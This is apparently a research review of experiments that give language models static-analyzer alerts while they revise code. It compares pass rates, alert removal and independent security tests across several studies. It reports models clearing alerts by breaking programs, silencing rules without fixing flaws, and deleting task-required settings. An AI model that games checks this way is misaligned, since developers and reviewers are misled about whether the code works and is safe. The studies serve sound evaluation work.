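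On those tasks, the rule can favor a revision that breaks the code. Suppose a draft fails its tests and has one medium-severity security alert and four Pylint alerts, for a total of 32 points. GPT-4o's revision leaves out a closing bracket, so Bandit reports nothing and Pylint reports only a syntax error, which adds 3 points, the same as a missing description. The revision beats the draft by 29 points. If GPT-4o restores the bracket in the next round but leaves two style alerts, the new version scores 6 points and loses to the one with the syntax error, unless it also passes the tests.

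Blyth and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their data suggest that it could. GPT-4o's revisions introduced syntax errors 189 times, and syntax errors were among the ten most common alerts at the end of the loop. The alert for Pylint itself failing while checking a file became more common during the loop, and the published weights include no penalty for it.

The most useful number would be the share of programs that passed their tests and had no security alerts. Blyth and colleagues don't report it, but their other figures put limits on it. In the setting with the fewest insecure programs, the headline figure is that 13.4% had a security alert, which leaves about 87% without one. But only 46.6% passed their tests, so the share that passed with no alerts must lie between about 33% and 47%.

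A recent rerun on a much stronger model shouldn't count as a replication of the security result until someone explains why its figures are identical to the original ones. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and tries ten techniques on newer models, including a loop based on the one by Blyth and colleagues. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the share of insecure programs falls from 42.67% to 13.79%. Blyth and colleagues report the same two figures for GPT-4o with three alerts per round, the number Kadam also uses. In the older study, 86.99% of first drafts had convention alerts, and in the newer one the same percentage had maintainability alerts. Kadam used a different model and counted alerts with a different tool, SonarQube, so three matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The older values may have ended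 up in the newer table by mistake.

If the rest of the rerun is sound, it adds a comparison that the earlier studies lack. A loop that calls the model four times should be compared with other ways to use four calls, such as generating four independent programs and keeping the one that does best on the visible tests and the linter. Kadam finds that the loop left fewer alerts than this simpler method on all four models. But another language model rated the loop's programs lower for readability and maintainability on all four models.

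### Clean reports on broken programs

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LintEval*, measure alert removal separately for programs that still work and programs that the model broke. They collected 13,061 solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Python and Java that each pass their 50 to 200 tests. Linters for the three languages report 171,662 alerts, about 13 per program, and two thirds of them concern style. The model receives a program and its alerts and has one attempt to clear as many as possible. The prompt also tells it to preserve what the program does and to make only small edits.

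The alert-removal score is the number of original alerts that disappeared minus the number of new ones, divided by the original number of alerts.

| Model | Programs that still pass | Alerts removed where the program passes | Alerts removed where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57.6% | 73.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.7% | 57.1% | 45.3% |
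| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53.0% | 24.7% | −88.2% |

These results appear to come from a sample of 498 programs rather than the full benchmark. The pass rates for each language fit whole numbers out of 244 C++, 203 Python and 51 Java programs, and combining those counts gives the overall rates. If the sample is that size, the pass rate for GPT-5.4-mini has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

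GPT-5.4-mini removed almost the same share of alerts from the programs it broke as from those it left working. A developer who is told only that nine in ten alerts are gone therefore learns almost nothing about whether the program still works. The odds that it does are still about two to one. If working and broken programs started with the same average number of alerts, about 31% of the alerts that GPT-5.4-mini cleared were in programs it had broken.

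The alert count does help spot broken programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest model in the table. When that model broke a program, the number of alerts nearly doubled on average. DeepSeek-v3.2 lies in between. In this small group of models, the count became less useful for spotting broken programs as the models got better at clearing alerts.

Compiling the code catches few of these failures. Of GPT-5.4-mini's failed revisions, 82.5% ran but gave wrong answers, and 10.5% failed to build. About a fifth of the revisions with wrong answers passed at least 90% of their tests, so a smaller set of tests could have missed them.

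Showing the model the alerts seems to cause much of the breakage. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that still asked for better code but left out the list of alerts. GPT-5.4-mini then kept 95.4% of programs working, compared with 68.3% with the list, so the list made it about seven times as likely to break a program. Without the list, it also reduced alerts by only 45.4%, half as much as with it, largely because it introduced many new ones.

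The figures for GPT-5.4-mini don't clearly support Deng and colleagues' suggestion that alerts push models into broader rewriting. In the programs that passed, the model changed an average of 69 lines without the list of alerts and 60 with it. The kind of change may matter more than the amount. An alert can direct the model to a line that looks odd but that the program depends on, and a model without the list may leave that line alone. The risk does rise with the number of alerts. GPT-5.4-mini kept 82.1% of programs with a single alert working, but only 63.9% of those with more than ten.

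A repair can also fail when it changes code in the right place. In one C++ example, a program divides two integers, which discards the fraction, so 7 divided by 2 gives 3. The model changed the type of the variable that stores the result, but the division still discards the fraction because that depends on the types of the two numbers being divided.

Traditional automatic fixers, which apply a fixed rewrite for each rule they cover and use no language model, also break programs. After Deng and colleagues ran them, only 76.3% of programs still passed, and in those the fixers had removed 25.9% of the alerts. This share is low partly because the Java tool only corrects formatting.

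Fixers are therefore somewhat safer than GPT-5.4-mini but clear far fewer alerts. They would lose this safety advantage if a developer ran the tests after each revision and restored the original program whenever a test failed, because every program would then still pass its tests. Assuming again that all programs started with equally many alerts, GPT-5.4-mini would remove about 62% of all alerts and the fixers about 20%. This requires tests as thorough as those for contest problems, which few ordinary programs have.

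### Training small models to clear alerts

Deng and colleagues also trained small models for the task. They had GPT-5.2 write cleaner versions of programs for 1,196 other contest problems. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to produce the cleaner version when given the original program and its alerts. The models learned by imitating these examples, without any reward for a clean report.

| Size of the model | Programs that still pass, before and after training | Alerts removed in passing programs, before and after training |
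|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 48.8% → 37.8% | −1.2% → 79.9% |
| 3 billion weights | 52.0% → 60.4% | 9.5% → 85.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 53.0% → 61.2% | 24.7% → 76.0% |

After training, all three models were much better at clearing alerts, but the smallest also broke more programs, which a count of alerts alone would have missed. The two larger models improved at both clearing alerts and keeping programs working, though unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 23.6 percentage points more of the Python programs working, but about two points fewer of the C++ and Java programs.

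Showing the models the alerts during training was important. When Deng and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write the cleaner program from the problem statement alone, it removed 47.9% of alerts, although slightly more of its programs passed (66.7%). Training it to write the original programs from the problem statements gave the highest pass rate, 68.3%, but the model then removed only 15.8% of alerts, less than before training.

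The quality of the training examples may have limited these results. GPT-5.2 broke about a third of the programs in the benchmark, so some of its cleaner versions in the training data could also have been broken. Deng and colleagues say they manually checked 10% of these versions and confirmed that the revisions removed the alerts and preserved the programs' behavior.

### What extra rounds add

Blyth and colleagues found that many programs stopped improving after three or four rounds. By the tenth round, the chance of a further improvement was below 10% in most settings, but about 20% when GPT-4o received one alert at a time.

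Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, found a similar pattern in loops that rely mainly on compilers and tests. They ran four published tools and a simple chat-style loop with three models, for up to ten repair rounds each. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gains. With a tool that translates code between programming languages, for example, the number of completed tasks rose by 31.7% in the first round, 1.5% in the second and 1.2% in the third.

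A large gain in the first repair round doesn't always mean that a model is good at repair. Kiecker and colleagues tested two versions of one code-writing tool. That round increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and by 871% when it did not, because the model then received information about what the tests required only after failing them. Linter feedback may have a similar effect, since a first prompt rarely lists the naming and documentation conventions that Pylint checks.

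Extra rounds can also reduce the share of programs that pass. In a three-round version of Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's alert removal in passing programs rose from 77.9% after the first round to 86.9% after the third, while the share of its programs that passed fell from 67.5% to 65.9%. For DeepSeek-v3.2, alert removal rose 10 points and the pass rate fell 3.8 points. These drops in the pass rate are small and could partly be chance, but they occurred in all three models tested.

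In the Java system by Ravi and colleagues, a linter stage solved almost no additional problems after the compiler and some example tests had guided the repairs. They ran the system ten times with GPT-4o-mini on 164 short problems and scored the programs with tests that the loop never used. The first drafts solved 71.65% of the problems. Feedback from the compiler raised this to 76.40%, and feedback from the example tests raised it to 79.51%. The linter stage, which allowed up to five attempts, brought it to 79.57%. That is an average of 0.1 more problems solved per run, while the results typically varied by about three problems from run to run.

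So the linter stage had no visible effect on whether the programs worked. Ravi and colleagues don't report how many alerts there were or how many the model cleared, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the heavy damage in LintEval. The problems were so short that the linter may have given the model little to change. The average could also have stayed the same because the stage repaired about as many programs as it broke.

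## Experiments scored by independent security tests

In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues compared seven ways of having a model write a program, five of which use a static analyzer. They used each benchmark, rather than the analyzers that guided the model, to judge whether the programs were secure.

### Seven methods and three benchmarks

In the baseline, the model writes the program once, without feedback. In the control, Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own code for up to five rounds without an analyzer. The two published repair loops are FDSP and PromSec. Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP once with Bandit and once with Semgrep.

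The paper introduces the last two methods, Comment and Steering, which both interrupt the model while it is still writing. Semgrep checks the code after each finished line if the code so far parses. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged code. Comment then inserts a code comment that begins "I will avoid this issue", followed by Semgrep's message. Steering instead adds the alert to the prompt, along with a recommended fix that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert immediately recurs, the model starts again from the first line, because an early choice, such as which library to import, can make the flagged line hard to avoid.

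The models Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash each wrote Python programs for three benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in how well alerts match real flaws.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it tests function | How it tests security | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 short programs | unit tests | security tests | rare |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | tests on the running server | real attacks on the running server | the most common one contradicts the task |
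| RiskyPy | 73 single-file programs | GPT-5.1 as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | on most programs |

RiskyPy should suit linter feedback best because of how its tasks were chosen. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose tasks in areas such as database access and shell commands, and kept a task only if a small model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. Their paper describes 101 tasks, so the 73 presumably come from an earlier version.

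The judge counts a program as secure if it has no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. To check the judge, two software engineers labeled the same 50 programs. They agreed on only 33, mostly because one was stricter and called 17 programs secure, while the other called 30 secure. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. On the programs where the engineers agreed with each other, the judge agreed with them 85% of the time. The judge is therefore not very reliable, though it is about as reliable as a single human reviewer.

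Verdicts on whether a program works are also partly a matter of opinion. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues asked three experienced programmers whether 30 programs worked, one rejected 3 and another rejected 24. The majority verdict matched the judge's on 26 of 29 programs, and the judge rejected the other three over small departures from the task. Some of the programs that count as broken on RiskyPy may therefore be usable. SecEvalPlus and BaxBench avoid this problem by running the code.

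### Cleaner in twelve comparisons, safer in two

On RiskyPy, four of the analyzer-guided methods led to far fewer analyzer alerts on all three models. The table shows changes from the baseline in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for working programs without alerts, and the second is for working programs that the judge called secure.

| Method | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
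| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 | +27.9 / −4.1 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +48.4 / +9.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +12.3 / −6.8 | +28.8 / +0.5 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +47.0 / +11.9 | +25.1 / −4.1 |

All 12 increases in the share of programs that work and trigger no alerts are statistically significant. Only two of the 12 changes in the share that work and are secure are significant, both with DeepSeek (FDSP with Bandit, and Steering). PromSec, the fifth analyzer-guided method, lowered both shares on every model.

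With 73 tasks, a real but modest gain can easily miss statistical significance, so the averages are more informative than the count of 12 against 2. Across the 12 comparisons, the share of working programs without alerts rose by an average of 30.5 points. The share of secure working programs rose by an average of 0.4 points and fell in seven of the comparisons.

The judge's mistakes could hide part of a real gain. Random errors cause some insecure programs to be counted as secure, which raises the baseline's score more because more of its programs work. If the judge misjudges 15% of programs at random, the true average gain is about 5 points, and if it misjudges 25%, the gain is about 10, still far below 30.

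### Hidden flaws or false alarms

Alerts could disappear from working programs without the programs becoming safer either because the models hid flaws from the analyzers or because the alerts were false alarms about code that was already safe. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimizing against an analyzer can make vulnerabilities harder to see without fixing them, but their figures better support the false-alarm explanation.

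In the baseline, the judge called 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure. The table compares these programs' share of all tasks with the effects of Steering.

| Model | Working, flagged and judged secure before guidance | Rise in working programs without alerts | Change in secure working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 21.9% | +21.9 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek | 45.2% | +47.0 | +11.9 |
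| Qwen 72B | 24.7% | +25.1 | −4.1 |

If Steering had only cleared the alerts from these programs, the share of working programs without alerts would have risen almost as much as it did, with no change in security. The close match is partly luck, since Steering also broke some programs and repaired others. But there were enough false alarms to produce nearly the whole increase without any hidden flaws.

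The outcomes for individual rules are a more direct test. Lunghi and colleagues count one case for every rule that interrupted a program. Depending on the model, 9% to 12% of the RiskyPy cases ended as silenced. Their other figures imply, by subtraction, that in roughly a quarter to a third of cases Steering cleared an alert from a program that the judge already considered secure. Clearing false alarms was therefore at least twice as common as silencing.

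Silencing looks more serious when the comparison leaves out programs that were secure from the start. These counts cover all three benchmarks:

| Model | Solved | Silenced | Silenced as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64 | 28 | 30% |
| Qwen 72B | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 1 | 9 | 90% |

These shares are upper bounds because the security verdict applies to the whole program. For example, if the model replaces an unsafe XML parser in a program that also has an unreported SQL injection, the case counts as silenced. A case also counts as silenced if the model clears a false alarm in a program with an unrelated flaw.

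This probably explains most of the silenced cases for the Qwen models. The rule against unsafe XML parsers accounts for 24 of their 29, and the usual way to clear that alert is to import a hardened parser, which does remove the flaw. Without this rule, Qwen 72B has six solved cases and three silenced ones, and Qwen 14B has one solved and two silenced, too few to estimate a rate for either model. DeepSeek has 34 solved and 18 silenced, so its silenced share rises slightly, to 35%. Someone would have to read those 18 programs to find out how many flaws DeepSeek hid.

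### The programs that stopped working

The other reason security barely improved is that many programs broke. Averaged over the same 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 19.2 percentage points, but the share that worked at all fell by 18.8, so on net the methods mostly replaced insecure programs with broken ones.

The alert count can be very misleading. On RiskyPy, FDSP with Semgrep reduced the share of Qwen 14B's programs with a Semgrep alert from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52% of the final programs had no alert and didn't work. PromSec left only 1.4% of that model's programs working.

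Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found similar damage from a simpler loop, in which two small models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B, revised their code if Bandit reported anything. The share of programs that worked fell from 57% to 30% for one model and from 72% to 38% for the other. The share that both worked and had no Bandit alerts still rose, from 3% to 18% and from 2% to 26%, because so few first drafts had been free of alerts. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem for three other methods, including PromSec. Static analyzers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work.

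The per-rule results of Lunghi and colleagues understate how many programs the guidance breaks. They give each case the first label that fits, and "did nothing", which includes every program that was secure from the start, comes before "broke". A secure program that the model breaks in response to a false alarm therefore counts as "did nothing". On BaxBench, DeepSeek's three runs produced 166 working applications without guidance and 121 with Steering, a loss of 45, but the per-rule table lists only 32 broken cases for DeepSeek across all three benchmarks. Lunghi and colleagues describe their rates of broken programs as upper bounds, which is true of how they divide the blame among several rules in one program, but the labels leave out much of the harm from false alarms.

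### The control without an analyzer

With DeepSeek, Self-Refine did nearly as well as the best analyzer-guided methods on RiskyPy.

| Method, with DeepSeek | Secure working programs | All working programs | Output tokens, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 |
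| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 1.9 |

So DeepSeek could find and repair many of these flaws without Semgrep or Bandit, and it broke fewer programs that way. The main advantage of Steering was that it used less than a tenth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) as Self-Refine. It saved less time, because running Semgrep after every line made it take 9.6 times as long as the baseline, compared with 18 times for Self-Refine.

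Even Steering's gain may come more from the recommended fixes GPT-5.2 wrote than from Semgrep's alerts. Comment, which passes on only Semgrep's message, left fewer secure working programs than the baseline when used with DeepSeek. But the two methods also differ in how much code they delete and where they put the alert, so this comparison can't show whether the fixes caused the gain.

Self-Refine did not help the other models. It had no effect on Qwen 14B's share of secure working programs and lowered Qwen 72B's by 9.1 points. Qwen 72B's share of working programs fell from 82.6% to 58.0%.

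Lunghi and colleagues conclude that guidance from an analyzer helps only when the analyzer detects the flaw, the alert fits the task, and the model is capable of the repair.

### How many flaws analyzers detect

On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working baseline programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. With so few alerts to act on, no method significantly raised the share of secure working programs.

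An analyzer can reach a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything, so the table also shows how often analyzers flag programs that pass the security test. The first three rows cover DeepSeek's working baseline programs. The fourth comes from *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) and the fifth from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026).

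| Code | Analyzers | Insecure code flagged | Secure code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Semgrep, Bandit | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | Semgrep, Bandit | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | Semgrep, Bandit | 94% | 86% |
| CASE-Bench | CodeQL, Joern | 60% | 27% |
| CWEval | CodeQL | 34% | 18% |

On BaxBench, alerts did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged nearly all the insecure programs, but also 86% of the secure ones. Such an alert gives a model little evidence that its program is less secure than any other.

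Yu and colleagues showed most clearly that code can pass a scanner and still be exploitable. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in 51 real projects. Each task has functional tests and an exploit, a working attack on the original flaw. They scanned almost 29,000 working programs written by six models, using CodeQL and a similar tool, Joern, with queries for the specific weakness in each task. This is easier than ordinary scanning, in which nobody knows what kind of flaw to look for. Even so, the queries missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke into, including some with off-by-one bounds checks.

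Some of the 27% may not be false alarms, because when Yu and colleagues varied their exploits, 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack were successfully exploited. CodeQL and Joern gave better scores to methods whose code merely contained defensive patterns, and their ranking of the methods agreed only moderately with the ranking by exploits.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) used human review as the standard instead. Human reviewers judged 61% of 1,080 AI-written samples secure. Semgrep classified nearly the same share, 60%, as secure, but its results matched the human verdict on only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL's results matched on 61%, the same rate as calling every sample secure.

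Feedback from a weak detector can still produce gains that also appear in independent tests. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini up to five rounds of CodeQL feedback on the 119 tasks of CWEval and scored the results with hidden tests of function and security. The share of programs rated secure by CodeQL rose by 5.0 points (six programs), while the share that were both working and secure under the hidden tests rose by 6.7 points (eight programs). This small experiment shows no sign of the gap seen on RiskyPy. One possible reason is that CodeQL flagged relatively little of the code, so the model had fewer false alarms to act on.

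### Alerts that contradict the task

The most common alert on BaxBench comes from the Semgrep rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host`, which flags applications set to accept connections on all network addresses. The tests need this setting to reach each application in its container (an isolated environment). The warning can be sensible on a programmer's own computer, where the setting may expose an unfinished program to the network.

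In 83 cases, the original application worked and this alert interrupted Steering. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Two of the three models removed it every time. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance and contrast it with the behavior of human developers, who tend to ignore false alarms and so leave the code intact.

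With DeepSeek, Steering cut the share of BaxBench applications with a Semgrep alert from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and had no alerts rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%. Nearly all the alerts that disappeared were in applications that had stopped working. After FDSP with Bandit, none of the applications from either Qwen model worked, and only 2.4% of those from DeepSeek did, because FDSP rewrote the address.

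Attack results can also be misleading, so an independent security test is only useful alongside a test of whether the application works. Under Steering, the share of applications that the attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because an attacker can't reach an application that accepts no outside connections. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

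The models didn't change the flagged code after every alert. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes while running, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of these cases.

### When models check an analyzer's claims

Models can be quite skeptical of alerts when they judge code instead of revising it. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), models audited C and C++ functions for vulnerabilities with notes from a static analyzer, some of which were deliberately false. The false notes were either false alarms that an existing safety check was missing or false assurances that a missing check existed. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and compared false notes with true notes about the same operations.

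False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. With them, one DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%, because the alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it found. False assurances lowered the same model's detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models in a follow-up. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

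Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. As an auditor, it disputed about three quarters of the false alarms, but as a programmer, it almost always removed the setting that BaxBench requires. The kind of false alarm may explain the difference. A model could refute Liu and Gao's false alarms by reading the code, but reading the code would confirm Semgrep's alert on BaxBench, since the application does accept connections on all addresses. That alert is wrong only because the task requires this. The instructions also differed, with Liu and Gao asking for a verdict and Steering asking for a program.

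Lunghi and colleagues propose letting a model contest an alert if it justifies the flagged code from the task's specification. The audit results suggest that this could work, but that the model might also dismiss many genuine alerts. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, but it also rejected 45% of the true concerns.

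Instructions in the prompt were less dependable than showing the model the results of a separate check. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised one model's detection rate from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant. Showing the check results raised the model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was 6 points and not significant.

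These results may also apply after a repair loop ends. If a second model receives the clean report when it reviews the code, it may treat the report as an assurance and check less carefully. However, Liu and Gao tested claims about specific operations, not clean reports.

### Replacing a parser and restructuring a program

Some alerts need only a one-line repair. Python's standard XML parser can be unsafe on files from strangers, and the hardened version has nearly the same interface:

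```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET     # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET    # not flagged
```

Other repairs change the program's design. A calculator might pass user input to `eval`, which runs text as Python code and so lets an attacker run any code. To remove `eval`, the model has to write its own code to parse and evaluate the expressions.

The table shows the percentage of cases Steering solved minus the percentage it broke, with the number of cases in parentheses. The true figures are probably lower, because the "did nothing" category includes some broken programs.

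| What Semgrep flags | Usual repair | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard XML parser | import a hardened parser | −6 (33) | +28 (99) | +3 (99) |
| `eval` | write code to interpret the input | −32 (19) | +64 (33) | −33 (63) |
| `pickle`, an unsafe way to store data | change the storage format | −50 (6) | +42 (12) | −21 (14) |
| command passed to the shell as text | pass a list of arguments | −28 (18) | −2 (45) | −4 (48) |
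| application open on all addresses | none that fits the task | −26 (27) | −23 (78) | −16 (82) |

The XML rule is the only one with a positive result on more than one model. The models differ most on `eval`. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, by the official labels, while Qwen 72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. The Qwen models often removed the flagged call and then failed to build a working program around its replacement.

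Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen 72B has five times as many weights as Qwen 14B but had similar trouble. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from a different developer, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Semgrep's severity labels didn't predict which rules would help either. The XML rule and the shell rule both carry the highest label, but the shell rule did more harm than good on all three models.

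Lunghi and colleagues recommend passing on only alerts with a local, unambiguous fix, and only to capable models, but they have little evidence for choosing particular rules. Only 11 of the 225 rules ever interrupted a program, and only six did so at least ten times for any one model. Many cases also come from repeated runs of the same task, so they are not independent.

None of these experiments gave linter alerts to a frontier coding agent, a system in which a leading model can run commands and inspect the results. Le and colleagues tested agents, including Claude Code, but gave them the results of attacks on the agents' code instead. DeepSeek's results suggest that a stronger model would handle the difficult repairs better. After changing the web application's address, an agent could also start the application and find that nothing outside the container can reach it. The models in Steering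 had no way to check this.

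## Experiments on long chains of revisions

Developers usually request revisions to a program for reasons unrelated to alerts, such as adding features, increasing speed or simplifying the code. A model can remove a protection while making these changes. In several experiments, programs go through many such revisions, some with a checker and some without.

The checker in these experiments often works as a gate, which only accepts or rejects each new version and need not tell the model why. Feedback in a repair loop can lead a model to rewrite code so that a rule no longer matches though the flaw remains, as in the silenced cases that Lunghi and colleagues counted. A gate that gives no reasons can't lead the model to do this, but it still accepts any version whose flaws its rules miss. Some systems combine a gate with feedback. *SecureForge* (2026) tests one that runs static analysis on the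 finished code, gives the model the line number of any error, and has it try again up to 36 times.

### Ten rounds without a checker

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten C and Java programs that they had vetted for security. Each program went through ten rounds with each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for efficiency, new features, better security or general improvement. They found 387 flaws in the 400 resulting versions, and their abstract reports 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds.

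The paper doesn't identify the round from which the 37.6% increase is measured. It must be a later round, because the original programs had no known flaws and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The sample is also effectively much smaller than 400, because each version inherits most of its code, including flaws, from the one before, and the four chains that start from the same program share its weak points. With only ten programs, one that is easy to get wrong could shift the total noticeably. Without human programmers making the same changes for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to the model and how much to the programs getting bigger.

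A larger experiment also found a decline, but most of it came from programs that didn't work. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned 792 programming tasks into 2,376 conversations with three requests each. The user adds features one at a time (expansion), changes earlier decisions (editing), or asks for cleaner structure (refactoring). The last request leads to the same program as the original task, so the same functional and security tests apply to both. The share of programs that were both working and secure was 20% to 27% lower after three requests than when the model got the whole task at once, and GPT-5 was a typical example.

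| How GPT-5 received the task | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|
| all at once | 51.4% | 10.9% |
| expansion | 34.9% | 11.9% |
| editing | 40.0% | 14.1% |
| refactoring | 44.3% | 10.5% |

Averaged over the three kinds of conversation, GPT-5's share of secure working programs fell by 11.7 percentage points, and its share of working programs fell by 10.4. Among the programs that worked, the insecure share rose from 17% to about 25% with expansion and 26% with editing, but only to 19% with refactoring. The expansion result may be too pessimistic, because Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three replies before testing it, and the pieces may not always fit together.

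Longer prompts don't explain the decline. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a secure, working program for 56.8% of one set of tasks when it received each task alone, and for 58% when two unrelated tasks came first. With expansion, the rate fell to 38.7%.

Repeating security advice in every request can produce worse results than giving it once. On the full set of expansion tasks, o4-mini scored 30.6% without advice, 35.5% with advice in the last request, and 32.3% with the same advice in every request. In some conversations, the repeated advice prompted a model to revise protection it had already written correctly, and the revision introduced errors.

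Newer models' code also deteriorates as they extend it, although this evidence concerns structure, not security. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, extend their own programs through three to eight sets of requirements. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Prompts that asked for good code produced a better first version, but the code then deteriorated just as fast. The models never saw these measurements, so they can't have been gaming them.

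A protection lost early in a chain may also affect code that the model writes later. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents write less secure code when related code in the project is already insecure. Its experiments cover only one step, so the idea that the damage compounds over time is an inference.

### Hidden losses behind a Semgrep gate

Chen and colleagues tested whether a gate prevents this kind of decline. They collected 24 single-file Python and Java programs that already had their protections in place. Each program has 25 to 392 lines and 5 to 20 tests, and they handle tasks such as database queries, logins and file paths. A model revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, giving 96 chains per model. The requests asked for features, speed, better security or something vague.

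With GPT-4o and no gate, 43.7% of the chains ended with more Semgrep alerts than they started with. The rate was highest for feature requests, at 52.8%, but even for requests to improve security it was 28.6%.

These figures include alerts of every severity. When Chen and colleagues ran three other models and counted only serious alerts, between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains got worse. The average number of serious alerts per program barely changed, rising by 0.13 with GPT-5-Nano, staying the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and falling by 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3.

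Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The rates for the four kinds of request average 41.0% instead of 43.7%, and none of them corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24. DeepSeek-V3's programs became less reliable in at least 62.5% of chains in every category of task, but the overall figure is 46.9%.

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-Nano and added an AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in accepting versions. The reviewer counted security problems, such as missing checks, in the first and last versions of each program. A chain has a hidden loss if the reviewer counted more problems in the last version than in the first.

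| What a new version must do | Chains with more serious Semgrep alerts | Chains with hidden losses | Total lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no gate) | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| add no Semgrep alerts | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| pass the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| pass the tests and add no alerts | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| satisfy the full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

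Chen and colleagues also tried two methods without a gate: security advice in the prompt and Self-Refine. Both had hidden losses in 10.4% of chains.

The zeros in the second column result from the gate's design. Chen and colleagues describe three examples of what such a gate lets through, all of which they confirmed by hand.

In one, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

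```python
def find_user(name):
    validate_user_input(name)    # the revision deletes this check
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new, which was correct for SQL injection because the query still uses a placeholder. However, the program lost a second layer of defense. If the function also rejected names that would cause problems elsewhere, the deletion created a flaw.

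In another example, the model was asked for more speed and replaced specific error handling with an empty handler that ignores every error. Chen and colleagues write that this matched no known static analysis rule, but it sounds very much like the pattern that Bandit's rule B110 detects. A gate that ran Bandit as well as Semgrep might have rejected the change.

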